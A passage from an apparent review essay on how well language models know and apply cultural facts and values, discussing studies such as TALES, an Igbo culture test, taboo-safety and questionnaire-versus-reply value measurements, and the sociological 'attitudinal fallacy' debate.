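In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) carried out such a check on stories set in India. They recruited 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each annotator read five stories of about 1,000 words set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in one of 13 other Indian languages. Six models wrote the stories. The annotators highlighted each misrepresentation they found, assigned it to one of seven categories drawn from earlier discussions with Indian readers, and explained what was wrong. They marked 2,925 passages, or 5.42 per story, and 88% of the stories contained at least one. Averages by model ranged from 3.5 per story for Llama 3.3 to 7.8 for Aya, which was designed to be multilingual and multicultural.

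These counts include more than cultural mistakes, since two of the seven categories cover faulty language and faulty logic, such as a school bus whose conductor hands out tickets. Plain cultural inaccuracies averaged only 0.8 per story in English. In the languages with the least training material, total errors were four times as high as in English, mainly because of faulty language, but cultural inaccuracies fell to 0.4. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the fall to those stories having fewer culture-specific items, which gave the models fewer chances to make cultural errors.

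The figure of 88% sounds like proof that models cannot use what they know, but simple arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose a story contains 40 cultural details and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The share of stories with at least one error is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

or 87%. The same model would score 95% on a quiz about those details. It could therefore produce almost exactly the observed figure without being any worse at writing than at answering. A story offers dozens of chances to go wrong and a quiz question offers one, so nobody should compare a percentage of stories with a percentage of questions.

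The assumed numbers are realistic. Depending on the model, the stories contained 46 to 87 culture-specific items on average, and the models misrepresented between 4.5% and 11.4% of them. The assumption of independence is less realistic. If 5.42 errors per story were scattered at random, only two or three of the 540 stories would have had no marked errors, but about 65 had none, so errors must cluster in some stories. This may be because models write worse in some languages, or because some annotators were stricter. Only one annotator marked each story, so the counts cannot separate these explanations.

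### Questions made from the errors

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant facts. They gave GPT-4.1 each marked passage, along with its story and the annotator's comment, and had it write a question that made sense without the story. Sixty-one people then checked the questions and corrected or rejected the bad ones, which left 1,683, including 568 in English. All six models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the key.

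On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly. This average also doesn't show whether models make mistakes in their texts about things they know, because most of the questions each model answered came from other models' mistakes. A model that knows about pakhala, for example, may never have put it on a wedding menu. Testing this requires each model's score on the questions built from its own errors.

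| Model | All English questions | English questions from its own errors | Questions in other Indian languages from its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 72.2% |

If ignorance explained the errors, the models should have failed most of the questions about them. In English they answered between 71% and 87% correctly, and on average they did almost as well on questions about their own errors (76%) as on the full set (77%). Gemini's score dropped by eight points, so ignorance may explain a larger share of its mistakes, but the drop could also be chance. If the six models contributed equally, each English subset has only about 95 questions and a standard error of about four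 points. In the other Indian languages the average was only 60%, so ignorance is a more plausible explanation there, as is difficulty with the language of the question.

A model could have guessed some of the English answers, because 165 of the 568 questions are multiple-choice and 80 are true/false. The scores pool all types of question, but one can still work out a lower limit for the other 323, which ask for a word or phrase with no options to choose from. Even a model that got all 245 multiple-choice and true/false questions right would have needed about 59% of the rest to reach 77% overall. On the same mix of questions, the lowest own-error score in English would require about half of them, so guessing alone can't account for either score.

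Ambiguity is harder to dismiss. Two people checking the same question agreed on whether it had a single correct answer only 68.5% of the time, and on whether the answer in the key was right 82.2% of the time. Ambiguity is unlikely to have inflated the 77%, because a question with several good answers will mostly lower a model's score, since a reasonable reply may not match the key. But it does raise a doubt about the stories. If some families in Odisha serve pakhala at weddings, the model's sentence may not have been a mistake.

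Some questions test something other than the knowledge the writer needed. In one story, a complex kolam, a floor drawing from South India, supposedly showed that a woman was educated. The resulting question presents two sentences about kolam and asks which is a cliché. A model that answers correctly can spot a cliché when told to look for one. This is useful evidence about the mechanism, but not about whether the model knows a particular fact.

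Selection is also a problem, because each story was sampled once and only wrong passages led to questions. A model that got any given detail right three times out of four, at random, in both questions and stories would score 75% on questions built from its own errors, even though it was no worse at writing than at answering. The scores on these questions are still good evidence that English-language errors seldom come from complete ignorance. To show that writing itself makes errors more likely, researchers would have to generate many stories that need the same detail and compare how often the model gets it right in stories and in questions.

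### Recognising an answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* compares formats more directly, by asking the same questions with and without answer options. Igbo is the language of roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. In the multiple-choice version, each wrong option reflects a particular misunderstanding, such as a Western assumption, a Yoruba or Hausa custom, a general African stereotype or a shallow description. In the open version, the model must explain its answer in two to four sentences.

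Eight models took the multiple-choice test entirely in English, with English instructions and an Igbo question, and entirely in Igbo. The open version used 59 of the 296 questions under the same three conditions, which gave 177 answers per model. A native-speaking linguist graded each answer from 0 to 2 for accuracy, depth, language and fit to the situation. The table shows the multiple-choice scores on the full set and the average accuracy grade on the 59 questions.

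| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Accuracy of free answers (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.531 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.102 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.074 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.062 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.062 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.034 |
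| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.006 |

On the 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0% of the time, but only 2.3% of its free answers were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model got more than 4.5% of its free answers fully correct. AfriqueQwen, which its developers had trained further on African languages, did little better than the general models. GPT-OSS 20B had low multiple-choice scores because of a technical fault. It returned nothing for 60.5% of the items, but was right on 97.0% of those it answered.

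Switching from English to Igbo questions mostly affected how well the models wrote. Five of the eight wrote significantly worse, while accuracy did not change significantly for six. The two smallest Llama models often got stuck repeating themselves. Gemini's accuracy grade, however, rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 entirely in Igbo. The study also asked models to answer the multiple-choice questions as people from two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi. The results barely differed between the states, but the test could hardly have detected a difference because the correct option was the same for both.

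Guessing explains little of the gap. With four options, a model that could answer 83% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 87%. Weak wrong options may matter more. One item concerns a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family. Its Western option is that people must divide everything equally "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that option for its tone without knowing the proverb. Even the smallest Llama models scored above 96% in English, which suggests that many items don't require much knowledge of Igbo life. Testing models on the options without the question would measure how often the options alone are enough to find the answer.

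The sample of 59 questions is small, but the 87% is uncertain by only about nine points either way, far less than the 85-point gap. The wording of some questions may have put the free answers at a disadvantage. For example, the phrase "which of the following criteria" in a sample question about what defines a good death makes little sense without the list.

GPT-4o mini's answers rarely earned even partial credit, so the strict standard for the top grade does not explain the 2.3%. The linguist could give a 2 only to answers that were completely accurate and culturally specific, and a 1 to answers that were partly accurate or superficial. The model's average grade of 0.062 amounts to 11 points over 177 answers. Four answers earned 2 points each, so three others must have earned 1, and the remaining 170 earned nothing.

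That pattern raises a more serious question about the grading, which one linguist did alone, under a rule to give the lower grade when unsure. The linguist classified 93% of all the English answers primarily as hallucinations, meaning invented content. For each of the 1,415 graded answers, the depth grade also matched the accuracy grade. The study's explanation is that an inaccurate answer cannot have real depth, which is plausible, but an accurate answer can easily be brief. A simpler explanation is that the linguist made one judgement and entered it twice. Without a second scorer, the 2.3% is best read as one expert's verdict, credible in its direction but not as a measurement of how much GPT-4o mini knows.

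The experiment also tests a different step from the one that failed in the wedding story. Even the open question asks about the kola nut directly, so the model doesn't have to notice that the custom matters. The difficulty is in producing an answer rather than recognising one, and other tests find it too. *MyCulture* (2025), whose design the Igbo researchers extended, gave 14 models the same questions about Malaysia with and without options, and all of them scored below 50% without options. In *MSQA* (2026), which asks for short answers in 11 languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 50.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% correctly and declined to answer almost as many. Current models still lack much cultural knowledge, and multiple-choice scores make the gaps look smaller than they are.

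### A strict scorer and a lenient judge

The Igbo study also tested whether a model judge could replace the linguist. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 1,238 answers by the other seven models. Its grades for language quality agreed closely with the linguist's, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Kappa was only 0.11 for accuracy, where Gemini's average grade was 0.57 and the linguist's was 0.05. The gap was especially large for GPT-OSS 120B, which averaged 1.11 from Gemini and 0.07 from the linguist.

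The linguist and Gemini produced nearly the same rankings for how well answers suited the situation, but Gemini's grades were about 0.8 points higher. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would have thought Gemini was a reliable judge. By the linguist's count, only 26% of Gemini's own answers to these questions were fully correct, so it may often have lacked the knowledge to grade other models' answers.

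The study had only one human scorer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from a lenient model and how much from a strict linguist. *JuICE* offers firmer evidence, because an error entered its reference set only if all the native speakers who checked it agreed it was an error. Ten models tried to find the erroneous passages and were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's marks that were right with the share of errors it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 0.51, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. These scores may overstate the models' ability, since earlier Gemini and GPT models had proposed some of the errors in the reference set.

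Model judges do better on some broader ratings. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) compared a model's ratings of how culturally relevant stories were with people's ratings. The correlation averaged 0.4 for English stories and 0.8 for stories in the local language. But relevance is easier to judge than accuracy. A story about an Odia wedding full of Odia dishes is highly relevant, even if it wrongly includes pakhala among them.

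### Whether writing is simply harder

In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) question whether stereotyped output from a persona prompt shows that a model is biased, as researchers tend to conclude. They point out that generating behaviour is harder than classifying it, so poor output may reflect the difficulty of the task. A model choosing among three countries can be wrong in only two ways, while a model writing an answer can be wrong in countless ways. The wording of the prompt and the sampling method add further noise.

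Their alternative, inverse socio-demographic prompting, turns the task around. The model receives some behaviour and has to work out which group it came from. The experiment used 57 English book reviews and 50 readers from India, Mexico and the United States, who had marked the words and phrases they found hard to understand because of their cultural background. Four models also simulated such readers. The models then ranked the three countries by how likely their readers were to have trouble with the marked phrases. A correct country in first place earned 1 point, in second place 1/2, and in third place 1/3, so random ranking would average

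(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61

Pandey and colleagues expected models that knew only stereotypes to recognise simulated readers more easily than real ones. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Aya mostly did better with simulated readers, but GPT-4o did better with real ones when it saw the phrases marked in a single review. When the researchers combined all the phrases a reader had marked across the reviews, every model's score fell close to random.

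The simulated readers looked stereotyped. Models agreed with one another about which phrases were difficult more than real readers did, and models and readers agreed with each other least. All the models marked "FDA", the US Food and Drug Administration, as difficult even for readers whose histories suggested that they knew American culture well. GPT-4o's results fit the idea that a model can recognise more variety than it produces, but they come from only three countries and one small dataset, and the other three models did not follow the pattern.

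Pandey and colleagues are right to present the inverse test as a complement to generation, because the test is itself a closed probe. Their argument affects how researchers should explain bad stories, but whatever the cause, a reader in Odisha finds the same errors, such as pakhala served at a wedding.

One can separate bias from difficulty by keeping the writing task the same and changing only the culture. *JuICE* allows a rough comparison. Its English responses averaged 4.4 confirmed errors for the United States, 5.4 for Bangladesh, 6.0 for Indonesia and 6.7 for South Korea. These figures include errors of language and logic, and different annotators read the texts for each country, so the exact order means little. Still, the models made plenty of errors when writing about the United States, which supports the view that long texts are hard in general. The extra errors for the other three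 countries might reflect bias. Bhagat and colleagues found a similar difference within India, where stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more error than stories set in large cities.

### Paired tests with newer models

Most of the models in the Indian and Igbo experiments are no longer current. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that pairs yes/no questions with open prompts about related facts. It covers nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Hani of China, whose relatives in Thailand are called Akha. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered eleven open prompts about each people in English and Chinese. In separate conversations, they answered a yes/no question about a cross-border tie related to each prompt.

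One model confirmed that the Hani and the Akha share a culture, but when describing that culture at length, it wrote that there was no cross-border connection. To see whether such cases were typical, the researchers had a Claude model score each long answer from 4 to 12, with higher scores for answers that treated the people as a community across borders rather than a minority within one country. The average was 8.50 when the model had answered the yes/no question correctly and 8.35 when it had not, a difference chance could easily explain. Results were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with averages of 8.45 and 8.79 respectively. On a sample of 144 answers, the Claude model's scores agreed fairly well with those of annotators who knew the communities.

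The absence of a relationship is weaker evidence than it looks. The yes/no questions asked models to confirm documented ties, so a model that tended to say yes would have passed many of them without knowing anything. DeepSeek gave the same answer three times in a row to only 71.7% of the Chinese questions, and this kind of noise hides real relationships. Each yes/no question also tested one fact, while the score measured how a whole answer was framed. Some of the open prompts were leading. One asks whether a water festival in China and one in Thailand are the same festival, which already suggests the connection across the border.

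The individual mismatches and the effect of language are more informative than the averages. Sun and colleagues report that 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers showed one of five patterns that reduced the people to a single nation, compared with 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers. Both models showed the patterns more often in Chinese. A model can evidently hold a fact but omit it more often in one language than in another.

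The gap is larger when taboos are hidden in everyday requests. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected more than 2,000 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a man a green hat in China, where it suggests that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models yes/no questions about the taboos and also hid the taboos in everyday requests. To invent an example, a user might ask for a funny card to go with a green hat for a colleague in Beijing. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 70.9% of the yes/no questions correctly, but 87.0% of its replies to the everyday requests contained something offensive in the culture concerned.

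Guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, so a score of 70.9% corresponds to knowing about 42% of the taboos. Only 13% of the replies to the everyday requests were safe, which is still nearly 30 points lower. The violation rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because He and colleagues kept only requests that worked as traps. They found that GPT-4o's verdicts on the replies agreed well with people's (kappa 0.85), but deciding whether a reply breaks a taboo is a much narrower task than grading an explanation of Igbo custom.

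*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) likewise found almost no correlation between models' knowledge of a culture and how respectful their responses were. None of these experiments shows directly that models fail to notice when their knowledge applies. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) come closest in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, because they changed the prompt in a way that should help only if noticing is the problem. They gave models conversations containing small hints of the user's country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac or the format of a phone number. The user then showed the model a picture and asked a question such as what the temperature was. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American one.

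When asked directly where the user came from, models were right about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they chose the right unit much less often. The researchers then told the models to work out the user's background before answering. This led the stronger models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to choose the correct unit about as often as they identified the country. They already had information about both the country and its units, but had not connected the two. Smaller models improved less. With no hints, models that named a country usually named the United States, yet most of their answers were in metric units, which is another sign that they hadn't made the connection.

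Units are an easy case, because every country has a standard and a single instruction is enough to point the model to it. A wedding story depends on dozens of customs, and few users could list them all in advance. Supplying some of this knowledge can still help. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* found that readers rated stories set in Egypt, China and Indonesia as more culturally relevant when the prompt included relevant cultural knowledge, in all nine combinations of model and country. The added text may have helped the models use information they already had, or it may have supplied information they lacked.

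## Values stated on questionnaires and values in everyday replies

Questions about values, unlike questions about units of measurement, have no single correct answer for each country. If a user asks whether to skip a family dinner for a friend's party, a reply can put duty first or the user's own wishes first, and either might be good advice. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the same values in questionnaire answers and ordinary replies to test whether a questionnaire shows which values a model's ordinary replies favor.

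### Scoring replies that the model did not write

The researchers started with two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, one with 40 items and one with 21. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. The items cover ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence (care for the people one is close to), tradition, hedonism and power. The researchers also used two versions of a personality questionnaire, with 44 and 10 items, which cover the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion. Eight open models with between 4 and 235 billion parameters answered every item twice, once with the scale in each direction, and the researchers averaged the two answers to limit order effects.

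For everyday replies, they used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real messages, each with five possible replies. Some of the messages were sent to chatbots, and others were posted on Reddit or sent to the American advice column Dear Abby. The dataset's creators had asked 681 people to rate how close the replies were to their own thinking and to fill in the shorter versions of both questionnaires. A reply was labeled "benevolence", for example, if people with higher benevolence scores tended to rate it as closer to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30. The labels therefore come from people who hold the values rather than from a model judge's reading of the text.

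The models did not have to write anything for their scores. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each ready-made reply. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is a tiny number, so they used its logarithm, log P(r | s), where r is the reply and s is the message. The result is always negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the reply. The score for a value c is

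score(c) = (1/|S_c|) Σ_{s in S_c} (1/|R_{c,s}|) Σ_{r in R_{c,s}} log P(r | s)

Here S_c is the set of messages with at least one reply labelled c, and R_{c,s} is the set of replies to message s with that label. The researchers average the log-probabilities of the labelled replies to each message, then average those results across messages. If one message has two benevolence replies with log-probabilities of −140 and −160, and another has one at −120, the message averages are −150 and −120, and the benevolence score is −135. They then rank the ten scores to get a value profile they can compare with the one from the questionnaire.

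The two value questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The replies correlated with the longer questionnaire at 0.31 and with the shorter one at 0.28. For all eight models, the questionnaires agreed more with each other than with the replies, though the size of the gap varied. For Qwen2.5 72B, the replies correlated with the longer questionnaire at 0.72, while for Qwen3 30B they did not agree at all (−0.08). The two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies, but a ranking of five traits is very coarse.

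The figure of about 0.3 depends on how one scores a reply. Every extra token lowers a reply's total probability, so a value whose labelled replies are long will get a low score. Qwen2.5 72B scored −162 for benevolence and −205 for hedonism. If each token lowered the score by 1.5 points on average, hedonism replies that were 29 tokens longer would explain the whole difference. When Song and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, the correlations with the value questionnaires fell to −0.04 and −0.16. They prefer the undivided score because it measures the probability of the complete reply. The gap between questionnaires and replies was significant with either score.

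Dividing by length does not correct for differences in subject. Each value has its own set of messages, and some subjects make any reply more predictable. Without this division, benevolence ranked first for seven of the eight models and hedonism last for five. The models may share a preference, or the texts labelled "benevolence" may be easier to predict. Comparing each labelled reply with the other replies to the same message would help to separate these explanations.

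The ready-made replies also may not be what the models would write themselves. To check this, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every message, then ranked these together with the five ready-made ones by probability. The most probable ready-made reply typically ranked first out of 15 for the two GPT-OSS models, but eleventh for the two Gemma models, behind all ten of the model's own. Song and colleagues therefore place their method between a questionnaire and free writing, and say that it does not capture how values appear in freely generated text.

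### Items that reveal what they measure

The questionnaires' results might agree because a model has stable tendencies, or because the wording makes it obvious what the questionnaires measure. A personality item such as "has a forgiving nature" practically names the trait of agreeableness. One Value Portrait item labelled with the same trait doesn't name it, and describes a disagreement over inviting a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

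To measure the difference, the researchers showed seven of the models each questionnaire item or reply with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the text measured it. The mean F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09, close to chance, for the replies. The comparison was slightly uneven because the prompt for the replies asked whether the text "primarily" measured the value, and a reply can have several labels. But software that compares the meanings of texts, without using the eight models, gave a similar result. It matched 77–81% of the questionnaire items to the right definition, and only 11–26% of the replies.

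Models also gave similar answers to questionnaire items about the same value. On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measured accounted for 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% for random groupings. For the replies, value accounted for only about 4% of the variation in a model's scores, no more than random groupings did. In people's ratings of the same replies, it accounted for 8%, compared with 2% for random groupings. The models' scores may have hidden a similar pattern because, unlike people's ratings, they automatically fall as a reply gets longer.

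Song and colleagues then tested the effect of wording by rewriting all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". If recognisable wording produces the consistency, the new items should reduce it. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the traits explained fell in all eight models, from 49% to 24% overall. Random groupings would explain 9%, so more than half of the structure above chance disappeared. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, and in only five models, which could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

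The result for values may be weaker simply because the rewriting did not hide the values very well. The models' F1 score for recognising them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.68 for personality traits. Both results might also arise because the new items are more specific than the old ones and sometimes more extreme. A talkative person, for example, may well stop talking when everyone else does, so people's answers to such items might also be less consistent with one another. Still, the rewritten questionnaires agreed somewhat better with the replies, as one would expect if the plain wording had distorted the models' answers.

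The effect of the wording seems to grow during post-training. In four pairs of models compared before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, tuning raised the share of variation that the values explained from 42% to 61% on the original items. On the rewritten items, the share stayed at 45%. Tuning had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in every pair, but with only four pairs, even this consistent result gives a p-value of 0.0625. Tuning also raised the questionnaire scores for prosocial values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching scores from replies rose in seven and fell in five. Post-training rewards considerate answers, and these are easy to give when an item openly describes a kind person.

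### Personas and the replies they leave unchanged

Song and colleagues also gave seven of the models eight persona prompts, which varied sex, age, political orientation and education. They recorded how each persona changed the ten value scores and compared the change with how the real group differs in the European Social Survey. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

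| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

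On the questionnaires, most personas shifted the models' answers in the direction in which the real groups differ, but too far. Relative to the spread of the ten scores, the shifts were more than three times as large as the real differences. The personas also changed the probabilities of the replies, but only 40 of the 80 changes (eight personas times ten values) matched the direction of the real differences, the number expected by chance. On the longer questionnaire, 62 of the 80 did.

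In the last column, whose mean is −0.03, opposite personas have nearly opposite figures, such as −0.59 for the male persona and 0.62 for the female one. Men and women differ from the population average in opposite directions, so this pattern would appear if both prompts had shifted the replies in the same direction. The models may have responded to being told to play somebody and hardly at all to who it was. In that case the positive and negative figures would cancel out however large the shift was, and we could learn little from the mean. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one would remove whatever effect the two prompts share. Song and colleagues see no coherent direction in the shifts. On either reading, personas that made a model's questionnaire answers more like those of a real group did not do the same for its replies.

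### Evidence that stated values do carry over

Other experiments have found more consistency. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to write 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and women's rights, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured how much a model's answers changed with the wording, the language and the format. GPT-4o and open models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across all three, and only somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models are less prone to the reversals that Röttger and colleagues saw in free writing.

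They also report that models were at least as consistent as people. On a scale where a complete reversal scores 0.46, Llama 3's average inconsistency within a topic was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. This comparison favours the models because the researchers scored them on the probability of each option, so a move from 60% to 40% "yes" counts as a small change. A person who is just as undecided has to give one answer, and switching from yes to no counts as a complete reversal.

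The two sets of results are compatible because the open-ended prompts still named euthanasia, so the model could easily recognise the issue. Llama 3 then labelled each text only as for or against. A researcher cannot infer from a steady stance on a named issue which values will appear when a user describes an ailing parent and asks what to do next. Chetvergov and colleagues found a moderate correlation between choices and free answers to the same dilemmas, which falls between the two sets of results.

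Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested culture more directly by naming a country in each prompt. For each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and work, they asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. On health in Nigeria, for example, GPT-4o mini disagreed with "social power" but chose the action that expressed it.

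Shen and colleagues call the gap between statements and actions substantial, mainly because the F1 scores for individual countries ranged from 0.14 to 0.67. These scores understate the overall agreement because they measure how well the two tasks agree on the values that a model rejected, and rejections made up only 20–30% of responses. Over all 7,392 cases, statement and action disagreed in just 14–19%. If a model accepted 75% of the values in each task and the tasks were unrelated, they would disagree in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of cases. So for most models, stated values helped predict choices. The clearest exception is GPT-3.5, which nearly always chose the action that expressed the value, even when it had just rejected that value.

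Some of the mismatches may come from the actions, which a language model wrote. For example, one action that counts as social power at work in India is making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and holding people to deadlines, which many readers would see as ordinary management. People with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% correct, so the error rate was 12%, not far below the rate of mismatches.

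Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. Llama 3.3, for example, had an F1 score of 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. Stated values may be a poorer guide to a model's choice of action for those countries, but F1 also depends on how many values a model rejects, so the scores are hard to compare between countries. The models also only had to pick one of two ready-made actions, so the experiment compares one closed-ended test with another.

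### From general values to national cultures

Song and colleagues did not vary nationality in their tests of replies, and Shen and colleagues, who did vary the country, did not test replies. The main lesson for culture is that a persona's survey answers need to be checked against replies or stories.

Recognisable wording probably matters here too. The World Values Survey asks outright how important God is in the respondent's life, which is an easy question for a model trained on many descriptions of religious and secular countries. But nobody in these experiments reworded such items to make them less obvious, so this is an inference from other questionnaires.

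A user's nationality may affect the values in replies as little as sex or education did, but this is conjecture. Nationality might have more influence, because naming a country also makes certain dishes, names and places more likely. Or it might change those details and leave the advice the same, so that a reply to a user in Hanoi mentions phở and one to a user in Lyon mentions coffee, but both tell the user to follow their own heart. A fair test would need messages about, say, family disputes, with readers in Vietnam and France each labelling the replies independently, because a reply that people in one country associate with tradition may strike people in another as ordinary politeness.

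### The same dispute about people

Sociologists have long argued about whether one can infer what people do from what they tell researchers. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, call this inference the "attitudinal fallacy". In their best-known example, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States in the 1930s with a young Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. The question did not describe the couple or mention that LaPiere would be with them, so it was not quite about the same situation, but Jerolmack and Khan argue that surveys leave out the situations in which people act.

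Survey answers can also be more favorable than behavior. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian found that employers' survey answers implied a callback rate of 61.7% for Black applicants with a criminal record, but the rate was 14.7% when such applicants applied. In a newer experiment, Forster and Neugebauer found that employers' survey responses to fictitious applicants did not match the same employers' responses in a nearly identical field experiment. Removing respondents who gave careless or socially desirable answers did not improve the match.

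Jerolmack and Khan accept that attitudes predict voting well, with correlations as high as 0.85, but they ask researchers to demonstrate such a link between attitudes and behaviour before relying on it. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined studies with 4,598 participants and found that attitudes predicted later behaviour better when people could recall them easily and held them steadily.

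The sociologist Stephen Vaisey defended surveys in 2009, arguing that people often cannot explain their moral decisions to an interviewer but can recognise the option that fits, much as a witness who cannot describe a suspect may still pick the suspect out of a line-up. American teenagers' survey answers in 2002 about how they would decide what is right predicted the behaviour they reported in 2005. Jerolmack and Khan object that the later behaviour was also self-reported, so the answers may match only because the two surveys were similar situations. Vaisey replied in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), calling in its subtitle for "many methods to study culture". Other sociologists answered that talk is itself a kind of action, as Tavory recounts in *Interviews and Inference* (2020). Jetten and Haslam, in *Not by Behaviour Alone*, point out that the meaning of behaviour is rarely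 obvious, so researchers still need to ask people about it.

The objection to Vaisey also applies to language models. When two value questionnaires agree at 0.74, the similarity between answering one and answering the other may be enough to explain the agreement. The human dispute also raises a problem for survey alignment that doesn't depend on how models work. Jerolmack and Khan cite research in which Americans overstated their church attendance about twofold, while Europeans did not. A model could match American survey answers perfectly, write stories that fit those answers, and still depict a country with twice as much church attendance as there really is.

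The analogy breaks down because an employer who fills in a survey and an employer who meets an applicant are doing different things with different stakes, whereas a model produces text both times. Its questionnaire answers and its replies to users are both conduct, though few users ever give it a questionnaire. People also remember what they have said and may try to live up to it or conceal it, but a model starting a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier answers. A mismatch is therefore not hypocrisy, and it gives no reason to treat either answer as the model's real view. In 1958, John Dean and William Whyte warned sociologists against looking for one real attitude behind a person's inconsistent statements, and the warning seems even more apt for a model.

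The evidence that supports using questionnaires on people does not carry over to models. In the Value Portrait data, people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, even for people whose data the researchers had left out when working out the links between values and replies. That shows some connection between values and everyday situations, but the participants only rated replies, and nobody saw what advice they would give a friend. A researcher can easily observe this in a model by sending it the same message a thousand times and reading what it writes.

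## Naming a culture in the prompt and leaving it unnamed

A survey item about "an average person in Vietnam" names a country for the model to consider, but someone who asks what to cook for their parents' anniversary usually doesn't. An explicit cue names a culture in the prompt, while an implicit cue only suggests one, for example through the language of the request or the mention of a local shop. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Location Not Found* that most closed probes use explicit cues, which hides the place a model would have chosen by itself. *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) also observes that most existing work explicitly tells models which culture to follow. Tests of free writing often name the culture too. For example, one prompt in *MAKIEval* (2025) asks for a short text about a person from a named country having dinner.

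A test question that names Vietnam can show whether a model has learned something about Vietnam, but not which country the model defaults to when the prompt names none, or whether it would use what it has learned for a user who writes in Vietnamese and takes the setting for granted.

### Measuring the gap

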